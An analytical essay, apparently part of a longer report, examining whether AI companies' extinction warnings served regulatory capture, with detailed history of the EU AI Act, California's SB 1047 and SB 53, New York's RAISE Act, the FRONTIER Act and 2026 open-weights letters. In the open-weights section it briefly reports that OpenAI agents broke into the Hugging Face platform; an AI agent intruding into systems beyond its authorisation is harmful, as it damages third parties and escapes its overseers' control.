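In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed to the people who had not signed. If talk of extinction helped the industry, he argued, the heads of its richest companies should have been the loudest in spreading it. He reviewed their public statements and found that Elon Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech company who had explicitly said that AI threatened human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about AGI arriving. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg had called the fear of an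 AI takeover closer to hysterical than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos had called it overhyped in 2018. Some executives below them were exceptions, such as Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed the CAIS statement.

This is a good answer to the claim that the extinction story is a plot by Big Tech as a whole, but a weaker one to LeCun's claim that particular labs wanted rules that would keep competitors out. Nvidia sells chips to every lab and would lose money if governments limited training, while Meta gave its models away and would have suffered under licensing. Both companies had reason to play down the danger whether or not OpenAI was exaggerating it. Microsoft is the better test because it had invested heavily in OpenAI and would have shared in any advantage from licensing. Nadella's indifference is therefore harder to explain on the capture theory, although Scott's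 signature makes Microsoft's position less clear.

Lovely also looked at what the lab founders had said before they had such large commercial interests in AI. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think people would go extinct. Lovely thought the early statements were probably close to Altman's real views, and that investors, lawyers and the prospect of regulation had since made him more optimistic in public.

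OpenAI began as an organisation devoted to safe AI, so a suspicious reader could argue that fear of AI may have helped it attract staff and money, and that Altman could drop the subject once he no longer needed it. Both accounts fit his public statements, but the early date rules out the accusation that he invented the fear in 2023 to get a licensing law.

### Sincere campaigners and the people who profit

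Professors have interests too, even if they are not shareholders. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published by Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, points out that frightening claims attract attention and let people present themselves as saviours. Such claims can also help academics win grants. The signatories included Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much AI safety research. Having signed might help a young researcher seeking that money. But these incentives reward concern about AI in general, including concern that leads to a total ban, and they hardly apply to a climate scientist or a professor of infectious diseases.

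In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described a more serious difficulty, which he called "bootleggers and Baptists". In parts of the American South, Baptists campaigned for laws to close liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because they removed legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for laws that the bootleggers profited from. This could happen even if the two groups never met and the Baptists were sincere.

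LeCun made the same kind of argument when he complained that Hinton and Bengio were supplying ammunition to corporate lobbyists. If he was right, the professors' sincerity made matters worse, because it gave the labs' proposals a credibility that the labs could not. Belfield's count is not evidence against this. Even Yudkowsky might help the incumbents unintentionally, if his article frightened legislators who then found a worldwide halt impossible and settled for licences.

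Yandle's pattern does not fit the CAIS statement perfectly, because the statement proposed no policy for anyone to profit from and the lab heads signed it openly alongside the professors. A policy might also be right even if some people support it out of self-interest, as a town might be right to close its liquor stores on Sundays even though this pleases bootleggers.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published a response on the same day as the statement. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), they argued that the greatest dangers of a technology usually come from the people who control it and use it to gain wealth and power. They thought the industry leaders on the list were in the best position to do that, and that the rules those leaders had proposed would "further cement their power". The three also argued that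 a reckless or malicious person using AI would be able to do great harm long before an AI could do so on its own.

Lazar and colleagues accepted that the advances of 2023 had perhaps raised the risk of extinction, and disputed only that it deserved to be a global priority when other harms were more pressing. They believed that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would require a scientific advance nobody could foresee. They argued that if the signatories thought it was close, the companies should shut down their data centres at once and hand them over to governments.

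Yudkowsky would have agreed about the shutdown. His account of the collective action problem explains why a worried chief executive might not act alone, but not why one would ask for a licence instead of a halt. Unlike the point about who controls AI, the argument from urgency depends on how far away dangerous systems are, so it loses force as AI improves.

### When a speaker's interests matter

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. An example is concluding that a warning is false because the person giving it profits from it. Many of the people who answered the CAIS statement with jokes about marketing made this mistake. Chollet did not make it in his documented posts, because he based his case against the warnings on his views about how AI works.

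It is not a fallacy to consider a speaker's interests when you have to rely on the speaker's word. If a lab announces that its unreleased model is too dangerous to publish and will not let anyone else test it, outsiders have only the lab's word, so it is sensible to ask what the lab gains. The same is true in the calculation above, where a signature from someone who would have signed anyway was weak evidence. But anyone can check Yudkowsky's reasoning about why an indifferent AI would be fatal, so it would be just as sound or unsound if an OpenAI executive had written it.

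Interests also help predict what a proposed rule will do. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) advises lawmakers to look past what each faction in the AI debate claims and consider where its preferred policies would lead. That question concerns the effect claim, and the list of signatories is almost no help in answering it. One signatory, Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, had called licences "a kinda moat", meaning a barrier that protects established firms, according to The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all*. His company released open models, so he had a commercial reason to object to licensing. But he evidently saw no contradiction between taking the extinction warning seriously and thinking that Altman's proposed remedy would help Altman's company.

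## What AI companies have done about regulation and open models since 2023

If the leading labs warned of extinction in order to capture their regulators, they should later have backed binding rules, especially licences, and pushed for thresholds low enough to catch smaller rivals. They should also have welcomed limits on open models, which compete with theirs at a much lower price. If the effect claim is right, the rules that lawmakers passed should burden small firms and open developers more than OpenAI or Google, whatever the labs wanted. Neither prediction has held up well so far, although there is some evidence for each.

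### The EU AI Act

OpenAI was lobbying in Brussels before the CAIS statement came out. In September 2022 it sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that TIME published in June 2023. The draft AI Act put heavy duties on high-risk systems, and OpenAI did not want general-purpose models classed as high-risk. In May 2023, about a week after asking the Senate for licensing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

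The two positions can be reconciled, because the European draft would have bound products that OpenAI was already selling, while the licences Altman described were meant for more powerful future systems. This fits the view of critics who think the labs prefer rules about the future, but a company that wanted any regulation it could get would not behave this way.

In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy led the push to weaken the rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. They wanted to protect European developers such as Mistral, a French start-up that publishes model weights. The final Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must then test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. Developers of free and open models can skip some of the documentation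 that others must prepare, but only if the model is below that threshold. Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, is above it.

The Act also lets the European Commission require a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, which a developer of an open model could not fully do. But the Act does not require anyone to get permission to train or publish a model. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that the Commission offers as a way to comply, but Meta refused.

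### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was a harder test for the labs, because it would have made them answerable in court in California, where most of them are based. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut down any copies they controlled. They would also have had to take reasonable care that their models did not help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

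The bill did not cover start-ups, and its shutdown requirement did not apply to copies that other people had downloaded. But a developer who published a model's weights would have remained responsible for versions that others modified with less than $10 million of further training. Meta, which opposed the bill, said it would deter companies from releasing open models. The objection was reasonable, because Meta could not know what strangers would do with Llama.

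OpenAI opposed the bill too. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government and that the bill would drive talent out of California. Google also opposed it, while Hinton and Bengio supported it. Anthropic at first withheld its support and asked Wiener to remove a proposed state agency and limit penalties where no harm had yet happened. After Wiener made many of the changes, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

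Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected in part that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, which complicates the claim that such regulation would protect large AI companies from competition.

OpenAI had asked the Senate for audits and safety tests for models above a threshold. California's SB 1047 offered much of that, and OpenAI opposed it. A defender of the capture theory could answer that the bill, unlike a federal licensing agency, would have given nobody the power to keep newcomers out. But OpenAI also became less supportive of federal licensing. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws, and in May Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By July 2026 he had partly reversed his position, telling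 reporters at the Capitol that he was open to mandatory testing before deployment and that federal auditing "makes a lot of sense", as quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*.

Anthropic's conduct is harder to classify because it asked for the regulator's removal. A company that hopes to capture a regulator has little reason to do that, but someone who suspects the labs of avoiding regulation could cite the request as evidence.

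### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must also report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had accepted the European code or a federal testing agreement as already compliant.

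New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried publicly that its fines could hurt smaller companies, even though the bill covered only developers who had spent more than $100 million on training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The amended law has the same revenue threshold as SB 53, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it while asking for a national law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had opposed it.

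Neither state exempts open models, but their developers can write a plan and report an incident as easily as developers of closed models can. Compliance is a smaller burden for the largest covered companies. If it cost $5 million a year, a company just over the $500 million threshold would spend 1% of its revenue on it, while one earning $50 billion would spend 0.01%. Even 1% is a small barrier, and the main duties do not apply to a start-up with $10 million in revenue.

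### David Sacks's accusation and the political money

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

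A week later, Anthropic published a reply from Amodei, who said the company preferred a national standard and had supported SB 53 only because none existed. He pointed out that the law exempted smaller companies, and said it would make no sense for Anthropic to hurt start-ups because so many of them were its customers.

The exemption answers Sacks's allegation well. The point about customers is weaker, because it applies to start-ups that build apps on Claude but not to rivals that train competing models. Sacks kept up the attack after leaving government. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences.

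AI companies, executives and investors have funded opposing political groups. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its largest backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports replacing state laws with one national framework, and its first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

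Brockman gave his own money, so his donations are not strictly OpenAI's conduct, though Mowshowitz thinks the group is mainly funded by, and acts for, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. The money most closely associated with OpenAI has still gone towards stopping state rules. Anthropic paid to support regulation, as the capture theory predicts, but a company that believed its own warnings would have done the same. To gain an advantage, Anthropic would need rules that cost its competitors more than they cost it. SB 53 may do so slightly, since Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework, but Google and OpenAI were too.

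### The FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

Congress has been working on a replacement for the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a broad June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The Institute for Law & AI considered it the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it as written, partly because it overrode too much state law. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, announced that on 23 July the two had introduced the draft's frontier provisions as a separate bill with four co-sponsors, and that bill is still a proposal.

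The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office divides developers of models above 10²⁶ operations into tiers:

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending over three years | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register |
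| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether risks are acceptable |

The scheme would license verifiers, and developers would not need permission to train or release a model. But the Secretary of Commerce could suspend, for up to 90 days at a time, any model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Disobeying would carry fines of up to $10 million a day. For a closed lab, the power to suspend would resemble the revocable licence Altman proposed in 2023. It would have much less effect on an open model already in circulation.

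Some defenders of open models dislike the bill anyway. Mowshowitz reports that the first critical analysis he saw conceded that the bill would not "kill open source" but objected that a regulator could move the thresholds. According to Trahan's summary, the regulator could only raise them, which would release developers from the rules. Mowshowitz himself worries that the bill permanently displaces state law, so if a federal official had no interest in enforcing the rules, nobody else could. The summary says that state attorneys general who opt in could sue for penalties, which partly addresses his concern. Still, if the labs do capture a regulator, a single federal office with exclusive authority to write the rules seems a more likely target than several state governments.

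On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

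According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the administration's AI task force met the six companies in December and told them to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports January dates for board reviews.

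The Accord costs small companies nothing, so it does not currently fit the effect claim. That could change if Congress or federal purchasers later adopted standards that the six helped write.

### The 2026 letter on open weights

The labs' clearest statements on open models came in July 2026, after the Chinese open model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American systems. US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged them to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". It admitted that nobody can recall published weights, but argued that defenders need capable models too and that depending on a few closed models is also risky. For example, after OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging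 Face that month, the company said it had to defend itself with a Chinese open model because closed models restricted cybersecurity work, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026).

More than 270 organisations had signed the letter by 3 August, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX, Google and OpenAI. Under the capture theory, no one would have expected Google and OpenAI to sign. But signing did not commit them to anything, and Mowshowitz dismissed the letter as a way to win approval while giving up almost nothing. OpenAI's release of its own open-weight models in August 2025 is slightly better evidence against the theory, because competitors could use the models.

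Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei denied that he was protecting a closed-model business, and said in a statement published by Anthropic that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked instead for export controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

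The same test could affect open and closed developers differently. A closed lab could pass by adding filters and watching for misuse, but an open developer might never pass because, as Howard argued in 2023, its users can undo the safeguards. Above some level of capability, Amodei's proposal would probably keep open models off the market while Anthropic continued to sell closed ones. Critics can therefore say that his company would benefit, even though he has not asked for a ban.

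Mowshowitz accepts this consequence. He argues that no law can both deal with catastrophic risks and guarantee that anyone may publish any open model whatever happens. If he is right, the dispute over open models depends on how dangerous they are rather than on the motives of closed labs.

No US or EU law currently requires a licence to train or release a model, and none bans open models as a class, although some government bodies ban particular Chinese models from their own devices. A bill for an AI "kill switch", introduced in the same month as the FRONTIER Act, would apply only to models that companies host themselves, so it would not cover open weights. In the most drastic American intervention of 2026, the government used export controls to temporarily shut down Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, an incumbent lab.

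### AlgorithmWatch's opposite charge

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, thinks the labs used talk of extinction to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with the tobacco companies, which resisted controls on smoking by saying the evidence of harm was too thin. He argues that AI executives used a new tactic, drawing attention to enormous future dangers so that discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information would look minor and only the makers of AI would seem able to control it.

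Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the CAIS statement, then praised the voluntary commitments of American AI companies. She later pushed to weaken the AI Act. He also notes that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 observed one.

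The sequence leaves much unexplained. The Commission formally proposed delaying and simplifying parts of the Act only in November 2025. By then, Europe had many other reasons to want lighter rules, including fear of falling behind the United States and China. Concern about catastrophe has also produced regulation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal almost entirely with catastrophic risk and probably would not exist without that concern. The executives' failure to pause proves little, given the collective action problem that Yudkowsky described.

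### Evidence that could separate the two charges

The amendments a company requests reveal more about its aims than its general endorsement of regulation does. Requests for licences and lower thresholds would suggest capture, while requests for weaker duties, later deadlines and voluntary codes would suggest avoidance. Opposing laws on present harms as strongly as laws on future ones would also suggest avoidance. Private documents are better evidence still, because companies don't write them for the public. OpenAI's paper to the European officials is one of the few that have become public, and in it the company asked for lighter treatment.

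On that evidence, OpenAI's record from 2022 to 2025 looks much more like avoidance than capture. But ordinary commercial interest explains avoidance without any scheme to exploit fears of extinction. Meta also fought SB 1047, while its chief AI scientist was calling doomsday scenarios preposterous. Supporting Kayser-Bril's charge would require evidence that the warnings themselves weakened the rules, such as lobbying papers that used extinction as a reason not to regulate discrimination or deepfakes.

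Anthropic's support for SB 53 is hard to explain as an attempt either to burden smaller competitors, which the law exempts, or to avoid regulation. But complying with the law required little of the company, so its support is only modest evidence of sincerity.

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of 28 July 2026 is also hard to classify. Its signatories, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies by the count in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Slowing the frontier would hold back the leading companies and give the others time to catch up, so it would be an odd goal for a company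 seeking regulatory capture, and equally odd for one trying to avoid regulation.

A simpler explanation is that the labs face a collective action problem. Each may want a limit that binds all of them but resist any that might bind it alone. People within a company also disagree. Brockman was paying to defeat supporters of state AI laws in the same year that OpenAI's chief scientist asked the government for help in slowing down. Endorsing the letter required little sacrifice from the companies, though, because it was a request for the means to slow AI research, not for an actual slowdown.
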